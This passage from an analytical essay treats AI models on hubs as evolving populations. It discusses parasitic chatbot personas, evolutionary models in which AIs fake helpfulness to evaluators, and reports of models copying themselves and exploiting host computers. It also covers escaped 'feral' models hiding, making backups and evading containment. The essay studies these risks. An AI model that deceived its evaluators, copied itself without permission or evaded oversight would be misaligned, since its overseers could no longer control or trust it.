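Developers on Hugging Face seem to be far from independent. In Lambert and Brand's data, most new derivatives were based on Qwen models, and Laufer and colleagues found that most licence changes went in the same direction. Neither result shows that models are coming to behave alike, since derivatives of one base can differ a great deal and a model's licence is separate from its behaviour. But both are evidence against the assumption that having many breeders guarantees a wide variety of aims.

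Feedback can strengthen a shared standard. *The sterile society* describes how recommendation systems and other AI tools promote what has already attracted attention, which people then imitate, and the imitations feed back into the systems. Over time, this narrows what people see and make. The paper is about online culture generally, but a hub that lets users sort models by downloads has a similar loop. Developers find the most downloaded models first and build on them, which makes those model families more prominent.

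When many developers choose models using the same benchmark, hubs become more like a farm with one owner in one respect, because a single standard shapes much of the population. But the people who write the benchmark don't control which models reproduce, and they may have designed it to measure progress without expecting anyone to breed for it. If it rewards confident answers and ignores whether a model admits ignorance, thousands of developers can push their models towards overconfidence while each believes they are choosing the best one.

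Unlike a climate, a benchmark is run by people who can change it. They can add a penalty for false confidence, and the operators of a hub can change which models appear first. These changes would not recall any weights or bind a developer who prefers the old ranking, but they would affect the choices of everyone who relies on the default. That group may be a larger share of the hub's users than any individual breeder could reach.

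## Does it matter that models do not copy themselves?

The comparison with breeding assumes that models reproduce. One objection is that models do not copy themselves, since people spread them by downloading a model file, altering it and uploading the result. In its strict form, the objection is that a model's derivatives are no more its offspring than photocopies are the offspring of a letter.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (Bodmer, 2022) comes close to this position. Bodmer, a geneticist, recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, along with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to become humanity's successors. He thinks this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate "completely without human intervention" and keep getting better at it.

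Bodmer's own general rule leaves open who does the copying. He writes that Darwinian evolution acts on any replicating system in which heritable variants with different capacities to replicate can arise. His main example of a dangerous replicator, a genetically modified virus, can't copy itself without a cell to infect. The stricter requirement that computers copy themselves makes sense as a condition for them to displace people, who could otherwise stop making them, but it is too strict as a condition for selection.

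### Reproduction with borrowed machinery

A virus outside a cell is inert, like a file on a server. As *The social life of viruses* recounts, Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan denied that viruses are alive, because without a living host a virus is "a mere mixture of chemicals". They may be right, but influenza viruses still evolve so quickly that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine.

*Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?* distinguishes "reproducers", such as cells, from "replicators", such as viruses. Every cell comes physically from an earlier cell in an unbroken chain, while a virus needs to pass on only information. Models are replicators, like viruses, because a downloaded file contains no matter from the server it came from.

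Some philosophers think reproduction requires more than passing on information. Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, relies on material overlap, meaning that part of the parent becomes part of the offspring. Models don't meet this requirement, but Griesemer also reports a challenge from Godfrey-Smith, who argues that retroviruses and prions (misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold) don't meet it either.

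In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith calls the virus's way of multiplying *scaffolded reproduction*. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* summarises his three categories:

- **Simple reproducers**, such as bacteria, can reproduce by themselves and have no parts that can do so.
- **Collective reproducers**, such as animals, can also reproduce by themselves, but consist of cells that can reproduce too.
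- **Scaffolded reproducers**, such as genes and viruses, depend on reproductive machinery that isn't their own.

The boundaries between kinds of reproducer are loose. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, and Godfrey-Smith places them at various points between simple and scaffolded reproducers. Cultural objects can also count as scaffolded reproducers. *Gender as a historical kind* gives the example of *War and Peace*, whose copies are made by outside machinery and exchange no material with one another. Model files are similar in this respect, but people also modify models and publish the results for others to modify, which readers rarely do with novels.

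Godfrey-Smith sets out three rough criteria for reproduction: there must be a new individual, it must exist mainly because of particular earlier individuals, and it must be of the same broad kind as they are. The objection to models concerns the second criterion, because one could say that a derivative model exists mainly because of its developer. But if the developer had applied the same training to a different parent, the result would have been a different model. Much of what the derivative is like therefore depends on its parent, and heredity requires only that, even if the derivative exists because of the developer.

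People have long done this kind of work for plants. Godfrey-Smith mentions that every Red Delicious apple tree comes from a single tree in Iowa. Some biologists would call the millions of later trees growth of one individual rather than reproduction, but he takes a permissive view of what counts as reproduction and prefers to ask how each kind affects evolution. Grain crops are a clearer case of selection. Domesticated rice keeps its seed until someone harvests it, so it depends on people to sow the next generation. Farmers have still changed it greatly by choosing which seed to sow.

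Self-copying is also a matter of degree. *Constructor theory of life* defines a self-reproducer strictly, as something that builds another of itself from generic resources alone. But it also quotes the biologist George C. Williams as saying that organisms delegate jobs to useful spontaneous processes, much as a builder lets gravity hold things in place. Models rely on outside help for far more of their copying, and that help comes from people. This matters because developers, unlike spontaneous processes, can decide to stop helping.

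### Heredity supplied from outside

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, goes further, arguing that outside structures can give heritable differences in fitness to things that have none of their own. In one of his examples, single cells settle on scattered reeds in a pond and grow into mats. When a mat dies, a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed, and the new mat resembles the one its founder came from. The mats vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, but only because the reeds stand apart and cells can travel between them.

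Rainey also describes an experiment in which his colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities, transferred two samples of about 100 cells from each to fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the green strain had taken over after 35 rounds because it grew faster. When they chose the yellowest communities, yellow ones persisted.

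The bacteria could not reproduce as a community. The plate kept the communities separate, and the researchers copied them. A hub works in much the same way. Separate pages keep the models distinct, people copy them, and each derivative resembles its parent because its developer starts from the parent's weights. The experiment is therefore a good answer to the claim that selection requires self-copying. However, it does not support the view that hubs are ecosystems, because the researchers were breeding for a colour they had picked in advance. The pond example has no breeder, but it is a thought experiment.

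Rainey applies the idea to personal AI devices. He accepts that they don't reproduce, but says they could if parents copied the contents of their own devices onto their children's. He argues that if a law made this compulsory, each person and their device would become a joint unit of selection. He anticipates the reply that hammers also evolve through human use and copying, and answers that AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from people and respond to them in real time. That difference could matter a great deal later on. The hammer is still a useful comparison when asking whether selection occurs, because people can select among hammer designs for centuries without hammers becoming dangerous.

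Properties first supplied from outside may later become internal to a lineage. Rainey expects continued selection on the yellow communities to favour cells that interact in ways that keep the colours balanced, so that communities would inherit their colour more reliably. In mathematical models, this heredity survived after the researchers removed the outside structure, but the bacterial experiment didn't demonstrate that step. The equivalent on a hub would be a lineage that at first depended on people to copy it and later no longer needed them.

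### Is the replicator a pattern of weights?

In *Darwin's LLMs*, Turtel answers the objection differently, using Richard Dawkins's distinction between replicators, which get copied, and vehicles, which carry them. In animals, genes are the replicators and organisms are their vehicles. Turtel argues that in AI, the replicator is whatever trait or pattern of weights makes a model more likely to be copied, and the whole model is only the vehicle. He thinks it doesn't matter that people build the models, because parasites also rely on hosts that other genes built.

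This is only a change of vocabulary unless some patterns raise their own chances of being copied. Most patterns probably don't. If a popular base model tends to end its answers with a question, every derivative may inherit the habit, producing thousands of copies. But if people would have made just as many derivatives without the habit, it didn't contribute to its own spread. Researchers could test this by removing the pattern, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether developers still choose the model as often.

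Some patterns would very likely pass that test. The patterns in Qwen's weights that make it good at programming presumably attract developers, who then copy them along with the rest of the weights. But nobody seems to have linked a particular pattern to the number of models derived from the original, and much of a model's popularity may come from its maker's reputation.

A helpful pattern also has to survive fine-tuning. Suppose models with the pattern average five derivatives and models without it average four. If fine-tuning destroys the pattern in 30 per cent of derivatives, each model with the pattern has an average of only 3.5 derivatives that keep it. The pattern becomes rarer even though it makes models more popular. To spread when it is rare, it must survive in more than four fifths of derivatives.

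Turtel suggests that traits might also spread through subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preference, such as a fondness for owls, from apparently unrelated data. This shows that a trait can pass to another model without the rest of the teacher, but not that the trait helps itself spread, since a fondness for owls gives nobody a reason to choose that model as a teacher. A habit of writing text that people like to post online would be a better candidate for a trait that helps itself spread, because later models may train on those posts.

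Separating the pattern from the model matters most when what helps one can harm the other. Some stretches of DNA, for example, copy themselves within a genome without helping the organism. On a hub, a pattern is nearly always copied with the rest of its file, so anything that helps the pattern spread does so by making the model more popular. Adapters and merges are the exceptions. A pattern that survived the averaging of weights better than competing patterns could spread through merged models without improving them, but recorded merges are rare.

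The objection can be answered without finding such patterns. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* contrasts the approach of Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull, in which replicators must pass on their structure intact, with Lewontin's less demanding one. Fine-tuning can alter any weight, so a derivative model may not inherit its parent's structure intact. Lewontin requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other in ways that affect reproduction, and whole models can meet that condition.

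### Personas that users pass on

The best candidate for a pattern that causes its own copying may be a piece of text rather than a set of weights. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas, or characters that a model adopts in conversation, that spread with their users' help. Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found a common sequence of events. A user reports that their chatbot has "awakened", begins posting manifestos on its behalf, and often shares prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Many of the texts focus on spirals and the persona's self-awareness.

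Users call these prompts "seeds". They also make "spores", stored descriptions that let them restore a persona later or move it to a different model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half produced the expected kind of persona. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that personas led their users into some larger project in about 30 per cent of known cases, not among 30 per cent of all chatbot users. It also quotes a Reddit user who joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

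This is a middle case between a model file on a hub and a program that copies itself. People still do all the copying, but what they copy produces text that encourages them to do it, which a file on a hub can't do.

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) applies the biology of parasites to the reports and, like Turtel, distinguishes the replicator from its carrier. It argues that a pattern of information spreads and can live in both models and people, while the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm its users. The essay predicts that such patterns will split into distinct strains according to how they spread, for example through long private relationships or through public posts. It adds that patterns that still look uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection.

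A commenter on Lopez's post doubts that parasitism is the right comparison, because users may believe that a sentient being needs their help. Their behaviour would then be misguided altruism, and explaining it would require looking at their beliefs. Lopez replies that willing hosts can still have parasites, and imagines an ant that is happy to spread the fungus that infects it. Both could be right, since believing the persona is sentient may be what makes people pass the text on. The commenter's point still matters for prediction, because nobody can say which variant will spread without knowing why people share one text and ignore another.

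The evidence for heredity is weaker than the terms "seeds" and "spores" suggest. Lopez reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find what they took to be their own insights in other people's posts. If the themes did arise independently, many personas resemble one another because they came from the same model, GPT-4o, rather than because one descended from another. Lopez's cases also come from people who post publicly, so they over-represent personas that encourage posting. To demonstrate selection, someone would have to trace which seeds produced which later seeds and count each variant's descendants.

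### What self-copying would change

The personas also show what can happen when people want to stop helping. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and Lopez saw the phenomenon decline that month. Users campaigned against the decision, and OpenAI restored the model within days. The company could stop offering the model, but its customers made that difficult. Nobody could have retired an open-weight model in the same way, and Lopez expects such personas to persist on open models whatever the large companies do.

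As long as models depend on people to copy them, a lineage stops spreading once everyone loses interest in it. A model that could copy itself could spread without anyone's interest. It would still need computers, electricity and perhaps money, all of which belong to someone, but it could take them without permission, in which case refusing to help would not stop it from spreading.

Self-copying would also change which traits help a lineage spread. At present a model spreads by pleasing the people who copy it. Turtel expects escaped models to benefit from hiding, making backups and cooperating with models like themselves. Attempts to remove these models could strengthen those traits. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, warn that any containment that is not completely successful selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

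Turtel adds that a one-in-a-million mutation needs to escape only once. That understates the difficulty, because an escaped copy also has to find suitable hardware, keep it and make more copies before anyone notices. The first escape would start a population only if the copy's descendants could do the same.

Müller and colleagues cite two test results that suggest some of the necessary abilities already exist. By their account, Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that current AI systems could replicate themselves without explicit prompting, and language models in a 2026 paper by Air and colleagues made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting vulnerabilities in host computers. Both results come from laboratory tests and do not show lineages spreading from hubs. Müller and colleagues say the ability to self-replicate is not yet a consequence of evolution, but they think it allows a transition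 to the ecosystem scenario.

The results also show that a running model may be able to copy itself, although weights stored on a hub cannot. If someone loads the weights into an agent, a program that lets a model issue commands to a computer, the agent may be able to copy files like any other user. Whether an open model can reproduce without help therefore depends partly on the software and permissions people give it after downloading it.

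Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AIs. Viruses have spread between computers since the 1980s, and some alter their own code to evade detection. Defenders adapt too, and in his view neither side has won permanently or caused a catastrophe. He thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them deliberately, and he expects a similar arms race. When a reader remarked that every processor has an owner who wants it for something else, Boudry agreed that a feral AI would face a constant cybersecurity battle.

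Forty years of computer viruses are good evidence that self-copying software isn't automatically a disaster. They are weaker evidence about software that can find new ways into a computer by itself, since people have supplied most of the ingenuity in conventional viruses. On the other hand, a capable model may take up many gigabytes and need expensive hardware, which makes it harder to hide than a virus, which can be tiny. The first difference would help models spread and the second would hinder them, so the comparison can't settle how the arms race would go.

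### What escaped populations keep

A lineage that people had bred would not immediately lose its traits if it escaped their control. One of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and have short jaws, and suggests that an AI bred to be docile would keep much of its docility.

The biology is more mixed. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies of feral animals and plants, which it defines as free-living populations descended mainly from domesticated ancestors. These populations may still live in cities or on farms and even receive food from people, but they count as feral because people have stopped deliberately supporting their reproduction. The review rejects the old idea that they simply revert to their wild form.

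Some bred traits persist long after animals go feral. Domestication shrank the brains of many animals, and most studies find no recovery in feral ones. Dingoes are an exception, with larger brains than domestic dogs of similar size, but they have probably been feral for at least 3,000 years. Behaviour can change sooner. Feral roosters, quails and guppies are more fearful, more aggressive and more alert to predators than domestic ones, though learning may explain part of the difference.

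Selection acts quickly against traits that stop a population from reproducing unaided. Farmers want rice that holds on to its grain, but that trait is nearly useless to a plant that must sow itself. Weedy rice in the United States has gone back to shedding its seeds. It still carries the domesticated version of an important gene for holding the grain, but changes elsewhere in the genome restore the shedding. In Southeast Asia, weedy rice recovered the trait partly by crossing with wild rice.

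Other traits change because their genes are linked to genes that affect something else. Among the feral Soay sheep that biologists have followed on one island since the 1960s, dark sheep are larger and fitter, yet the dark coat is becoming rarer because its gene lies close to other genetic material with opposing effects on size and fitness. Many studies of feral animals also compare them with domestic breeds that aren't their actual ancestors, so some of the differences may have existed before the animals escaped.

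In a self-copying model, the trait most like a crop holding on to its grain would be waiting for a person's permission to copy. Any variant that stopped waiting would leave more copies, so selection would act against this restraint from the start. The restraint could remain in the weights and still fail if some other change bypassed it, or a merge with a less restrained model could introduce the tendency to copy without permission. Politeness towards users might last much longer, provided it didn't interfere with copying.

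Rice and sheep can't reproduce for long without producing new variants, but a computer can copy a file exactly. An escaped model that only duplicated itself would keep all its bred traits, good and bad, and its copies would have no differences for selection to act on. To evolve as feral rice did, it would also have to fine-tune itself, merge with other models or pick up changes in some other way.

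## Would the traits that users select for be selfish ones?

Selfish traits could be a concern even before models escape, while people still do all the copying. Users can copy a trait without noticing it, and they can misjudge the traits they do notice.

### Useful, malicious and selfish traits

Popular traits differ in whom they benefit and whom they harm. A *useful* trait, such as running on a cheap laptop or writing correct code, benefits the person who chose the model. A *malicious-use* trait, such as willingness to write fraudulent emails, helps that person harm somebody else. A *selfish* trait helps the model spread but harms its users or hosts. For example, a model that states guesses as facts might attract people who mistake confidence for knowledge, and who would then act on its wrong answers.

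The same change to a model can be useful to one person and help another do harm. If a developer removes a model's refusals, a crime novelist can get a murder scene written and a swindler can get help with a fraud. The model doesn't spread at the user's expense in either case. Removing refusals can therefore be a serious safety problem without supporting Hendrycks's selfishness premise.

Flattery and companionship are harder to classify, because enjoying a conversation is a real benefit. One test is whether users would still choose the model if they knew about the trait and its effects on them. Someone who wants cheering up after a bad day probably would, but someone who loses their savings on a business plan that the model called brilliant probably wouldn't.

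To count as selfish, a trait also has to help the model spread. Suppose a companion model discourages a lonely user from seeing friends, so the user spends more time talking to it. On a hub, those extra hours don't add to the model's downloads or derivatives. The habit could still spread indirectly, for instance if attached users recommend the model or fine-tune their own versions. By contrast, the owner of a platform that hosts models and earns money from the time people spend on it has a direct reason to prefer models that people find hard to stop using.

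### Can later selection undo a developer's work?

Müller and colleagues write that other pressures can act on a model even if its developer selects for docility. Besides engagement and usefulness in attacks, they list virality, evasion of filters and the rush to market. In the passage that Boudry quotes, they conclude that these pressures can bring back "selfish" traits that the developer had bred out.

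Many of the traits on this list aren't selfish in the narrow sense. Evading filters and attacking computers are malicious-use traits, because they serve people who want to do those things. A rush to market produces careless models, which may be no better at spreading than careful ones. Engagement is the best example of a selfish trait, because the platform profits from it while the user is worse off.

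Since Boudry regards the people who select for such traits as breeders, he thinks calling the results "selfish" adds nothing, like saying that poodle genes manipulate our fondness for fluffy dogs when people bred poodles to be fluffy. Müller and colleagues asked who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose and cannabis for more THC. Boudry replies that if this is all they mean by manipulation, it is a familiar worry about addiction.

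This answer works well for malicious use but less well for engagement. A platform owner who selects a model because it keeps people using it is pursuing a human purpose, but the trait still meets the definition of selfish if it harms those users. Boudry's point does affect the remedy, because a law or a lawsuit can target an owner who chose the trait, while there may be nobody to sue if it spread without anyone wanting it.

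Consumers can also favour unselfish AI. Human Progress argues that current selection mostly does so, because people want friendly, accurate AI and companies react frantically when a chatbot encourages suicide or tells people to leave their spouses. Boudry describes strong pressure for obedient and cooperative systems, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". Sycophancy fits poorly with the other traits, however. Pressure to please users works well against insults and threats, which they notice at once, but it can favour flattery, because people may notice the praise and not the harm it does them.

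### Does a model gain anything by deceiving?

Boudry argues that current models show only the appearance of deception, which seems the clearest selfish trait a model could have. In biology, he says, deception helps the deceiver to survive or reproduce. A moth with a deceptive wing pattern doesn't know that it is deceiving anything, but whether the deception works affects how common its genes become. The future spread of a deployed language model, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures."

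Boudry argues that when models do produce deceptive statements, they are imitating human writing, in which people deceive one another. They therefore continue a story about a rogue machine the way such stories usually go. Müller and colleagues reply that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may use it to gain leverage over people.

Boudry is right about a single conversation, since a model gains no offspring by fooling one user. But the moth's advantage comes from a tendency shared by many moths, and models can have tendencies too. Suppose two versions of a model differ only in that one admits ignorance and the other bluffs. If developers prefer the bluffing version and build on it more often, bluffing becomes more common for much the same reason that the pattern on the moth's wings did. The model may first have learned to bluff by imitating people, but that matters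 no more here than which chance mutation first changed the moth's wings.

Drexler's remark also describes a laboratory better than a hub. Engineers in a laboratory adjust parameters and training procedures, while hub users pick whole models from a list, and a model that nobody picks has no derivatives.

Boudry sets a reasonable standard for a Darwinian account of deception. Deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be heritable and advantageous where selection takes place. He thinks deceptiveness is currently a disadvantage, because companies retrain models that deceive. But retraining corrects only the faults a company notices, and on a hub it covers only the company's own releases.

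### Aggressive hens and weeds that look like crops

Farmers have sometimes selected against their own interests without knowing it. A breeder who keeps several hens to a cage and breeds from the best layers may also be selecting for aggression, because a hen can lay more eggs than her cagemates by bullying them.

Suppose hens are kept four to a cage, and a calm hen lays 250 eggs a year. Each aggressive hen lays 20 more but makes each of her three cagemates lay 50 fewer. A cage of calm hens lays 1,000 eggs. If one of the four is aggressive, she lays 270 and the others lay 200 each, so she looks like the best hen to breed from even though the cage total has fallen to 870. If all four are aggressive, each lays 120 and the total falls to 480.

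The numbers are invented, but breeders do face this problem. In an experiment published in 1996, the poultry geneticist William Muir selected hens by the performance of whole family groups that shared a cage. Within a few generations, deaths in the cages fell steeply and egg production rose.

Weeds can come to resemble crops because farmers try to remove them. Rye began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley. Farmers pulled out plants that looked out of place and sieved out seeds of the wrong size, so the rye most like the crop survived. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov described this process in the early twentieth century. Hand weeding has had a similar effect in rice fields, where some barnyard grass seedlings are hard to tell from young rice.

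In both cases, people selected on an imperfect sign of value. The breeder counted one hen's eggs instead of the cage's, and the farmer judged plants by their looks. We can write such a sign as

$$S = V + D$$

where $V$ is real value and $D$ is anything that improves the sign without adding value. For a model, $V$ might be the accuracy of its answers and $D$ a confident manner. If the average number of offspring rises in a straight line with $S$, the selection term of the Price equation for $D$ is proportional to

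$$\mathrm{Var}(D) + \mathrm{Cov}(V,D)$$

Selection therefore increases $D$ unless models with a more impressive manner also have considerably less real value. If manner and real value are unrelated and equally heritable, each improves in proportion to its variance. Four fifths of the improvement in $S$ is then genuine if the variance in real value is four times the variance in manner, but only half is genuine if the variances are equal. Users choosing among the best models, which may differ little in ability, could therefore be selecting largely for manner.

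Of the two cases, the weeds are closer to models on a hub. The aggressive hen gains by harming her cagemates. AI agents working in a team might be in a similar position, but someone running a single downloaded model has no such group. Large grains that stay on the stalk made rye more like wheat, but they also made it worth eating, and farmers eventually grew it on purpose. This kind of imitation does no harm if the easiest way to look valuable is to have the traits people want.

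### Language models in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up an experiment in which money was the sign of value. Each run had 20 agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

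Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, while in the other they instead paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". They never told the agents the rules or whether their answers were right, so the agents couldn't plan around the rules.

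In a third condition the researchers removed two agents at random in every round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen ones. This kept inheritance and variation but took away selection. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
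| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The charge for tokens made accuracy collapse, even though it didn't reward wrong answers. A language model gets these sums right mostly by writing out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy correlated at 0.82. Later prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. The average agent was still writing 160 tokens for a fee that covered only 100, so selection for brevity probably hadn't finished.

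Accuracy also rose in the random-removal condition, by 29 points, about half the 57-point rise in the market with fines. With only ten runs, the 29-point rise was not statistically significant. Still, some of the improvement in the market with fines may be directed change, if the model that rewrote the prompts tended to add instructions to work more carefully. The same tendency would have worked against the collapse in the token market, so the collapse is better evidence of selection.

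The silent prompts fit the narrow definition of selfish because they were heritable and spread at the expense of whoever paid for the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues say that the result resembles the selfishness Hendrycks described, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. They also cite Ramsey and Tao's 2026 article *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. In this market, at least, the damage came from a link between brevity and error that the payment rule didn't account for, not from a selfish motive.

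Boudry could fairly call this experiment domestication, because the researchers wrote the payment rule, but it still produced wrong answers. However, few customers pay the same for right and wrong answers, and Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do worse where people check the work. Hub users would soon abandon a model that got nine sums out of ten wrong, but they might not notice if a cheaper model made one extra mistake in a hundred.

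### What happens when approval is the sign

User approval is a better proxy than a token bill for what decides a model's success on a hub. Pilgrim and colleagues summarise several relevant studies. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that training models for human approval can produce sycophancy at the expense of accuracy. El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned agents to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting, and harmful behaviour increased as well. Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

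These studies suggest that pursuing approval can favour manner over substance, but the changes they observed came from training or from agents revising themselves, not from users selecting among models. Competition doesn't always lead to harmful traits. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game about giving for ten generations, keeping the more successful half each time. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed unreliably with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. The experiment can't separate the effects of selection from those of a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies, but the differences between models suggest that the same rules can lead to opposite results.

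The large studies of adoption on Hugging Face don't answer this question, because neither Wu and colleagues nor Lambert and Brand recorded whether a model flatters people, acts as a companion or refuses requests. The hub does host models without refusals, and *Safety Direction Adapter* included some in its sample. An upload shows that one developer wanted such a model, but not that other people build on it more often than on similar models that refuse.

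The campaign to bring back GPT-4o is a sign that people can become attached to a model. But GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers, and the users who campaigned may not have been typical. Their attachment also doesn't show that the model harmed them. Some may have known what they were getting and still preferred it.

### When human judgement decides which models reproduce

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out what would happen if how an AI appears affected how much it reproduces. In his model, AI programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which is the program's fitness. He represents evolution as a tree that keeps branching into new designs, because a successor may differ greatly from its parent and the process never returns to an earlier design.

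Fitness can fall in this model, for example if every program designs a slightly worse successor. Harris therefore adds a condition he calls *η-locking*, which requires every program to have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy produces only further copies with the same fitness, so good designs can't disappear. If there is also an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach, the population's average approaches it.

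Harris then divides fitness into capability and deception of human evaluators:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

Here $f_C$ is the fitness a program gains by being useful, and $f_D$ is the fitness it gains by misleading the people who judge it. He assumes that the two vary independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Total fitness can then reach its limit only if both parts reach theirs, so evolution maximises deception along with capability.

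For example, suppose capability can contribute at most 10 units and deception at most 3. A locked lineage with 10 units of capability and 2 of deception grows twelvefold each generation, while one with 10 and 3 grows thirteenfold. If they start at equal size, the more deceptive lineage is about eleven times as large after 30 generations. Selection for capability does not prevent this, because both lineages already have the maximum capability.

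The proof depends on deception gaining resources for a program. If evaluators caught every deceptive strategy and withdrew resources, honesty would have the highest $f_D$ and the population would become honest. But if even one reachable deceptive strategy escaped detection and gained resources, selection would favour it instead. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since a more capable program might be better at deceiving, or might have less need to.

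Hub models don't design their own successors, and Harris leaves out merging and any interaction between programs. A hub keeps old files, which is a little like locking. But an old model loses users as better ones appear, whereas fitness in his theory stays fixed. His conclusion about deception is still relevant, because human judgement largely determines which models on a hub have descendants.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a computational task. He acknowledges that programs could still find ways to score well without being useful, but they would face no specific pressure to deceive human judges. The simulated market supports his caution. Its payment rule involved no human judgement, and agents could succeed with wrong answers without deceiving anyone.

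### When does helping people pay?

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when selection would favour AI systems that help people. In the model, an *aligned* AI uses a fraction $c$ of its resources to serve humans, while a *self-directed* one uses everything to make more of itself. For selection to favour it, a helpful lineage needs some return that its competitors don't get. Making humanity richer or more numerous isn't enough, because competing AI lineages share that benefit without providing the service.

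People can provide that return in two ways. They can reward helpful systems in normal times, or they can restore them after a failure that affects a whole lineage at once, such as a fault in shared hardware. If people offer only restoration, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The symbols mean the following:

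- $p$ is the chance of a shared failure in each generation.
- $s$ is how accurately people direct their help, from one half (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The formula applies when $s$ is above one half.
- $h_A$ is the lineage's ability to restore itself.
- $h_H$ is the ability of humans to restore it.

If the failure rate is 5 per cent, the cost of helping is 10 per cent and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours aligned behaviour half the time when accuracy is perfect. That share falls to about 18 per cent at 80 per cent accuracy, and to zero below roughly 74 per cent accuracy. If the lineage can restore itself about 53 per cent as well as people can, selection doesn't favour aligned behaviour even with perfect accuracy.

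Rewards in normal times give a more hopeful result. If $B$ is the size of the reward relative to the normal number of offspring, selection favours full alignment whenever

$$(2s-1)B \ge c$$

If users identify helpful models with 80 per cent accuracy and helping reduces a model's reproductive success by 10 per cent, a reward of about 17 per cent is enough for selection to favour helpfulness. On a hub, a model's reproductive success depends almost entirely on being chosen, so the potential reward is large. Selection by hub users could therefore strongly favour helpful models, if users can tell real help from imitation.

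Lo and Zhao examine such imitation in a separate calculation about human control. Evaluators penalise systems that they judge to be self-directed, but they are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Being genuinely helpful reduces a system's offspring by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness reduces them by 15 per cent, and escaping control reduces them by 20 per cent. The table compares each type's growth rate with that of a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

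| Share of offspring lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Genuine helpfulness grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-directed systems, and a stronger one does too much damage to helpful systems that evaluators misjudge, while systems that fake helpfulness always pass.

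The example also assumes that faking reduces growth more than helping does. If faking reduced growth by only 5 per cent, the faking type would always grow at 0.95 and the helpful type could never exceed 0.90, so no penalty would make genuine helpfulness the best strategy. Flattery may be a case like this, because agreeing with a user takes less skill than correcting them. Writing a program that passes a thorough set of tests is more like rye growing large grains, since the easiest way to appear competent may be to write a good program.

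Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because the costs and accuracies are hard to estimate. They also treat behaviour as an inherited probability, and most of their results assume that the population has already adapted to its circumstances.

They also consider what happens after people give up control, which is roughly what a developer does by releasing a model's weights. If nobody rewards alignment and it reduces a lineage's offspring by 5 per cent, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in 50 generations. After three generations, however, it is still at about 86 per cent. Few recorded lineages on Hugging Face are deeper than that, so selection this slow has had little time to undo developers' work, though a single developer can undo it in one generation by removing a model's refusals.

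## What observations would count as evidence?

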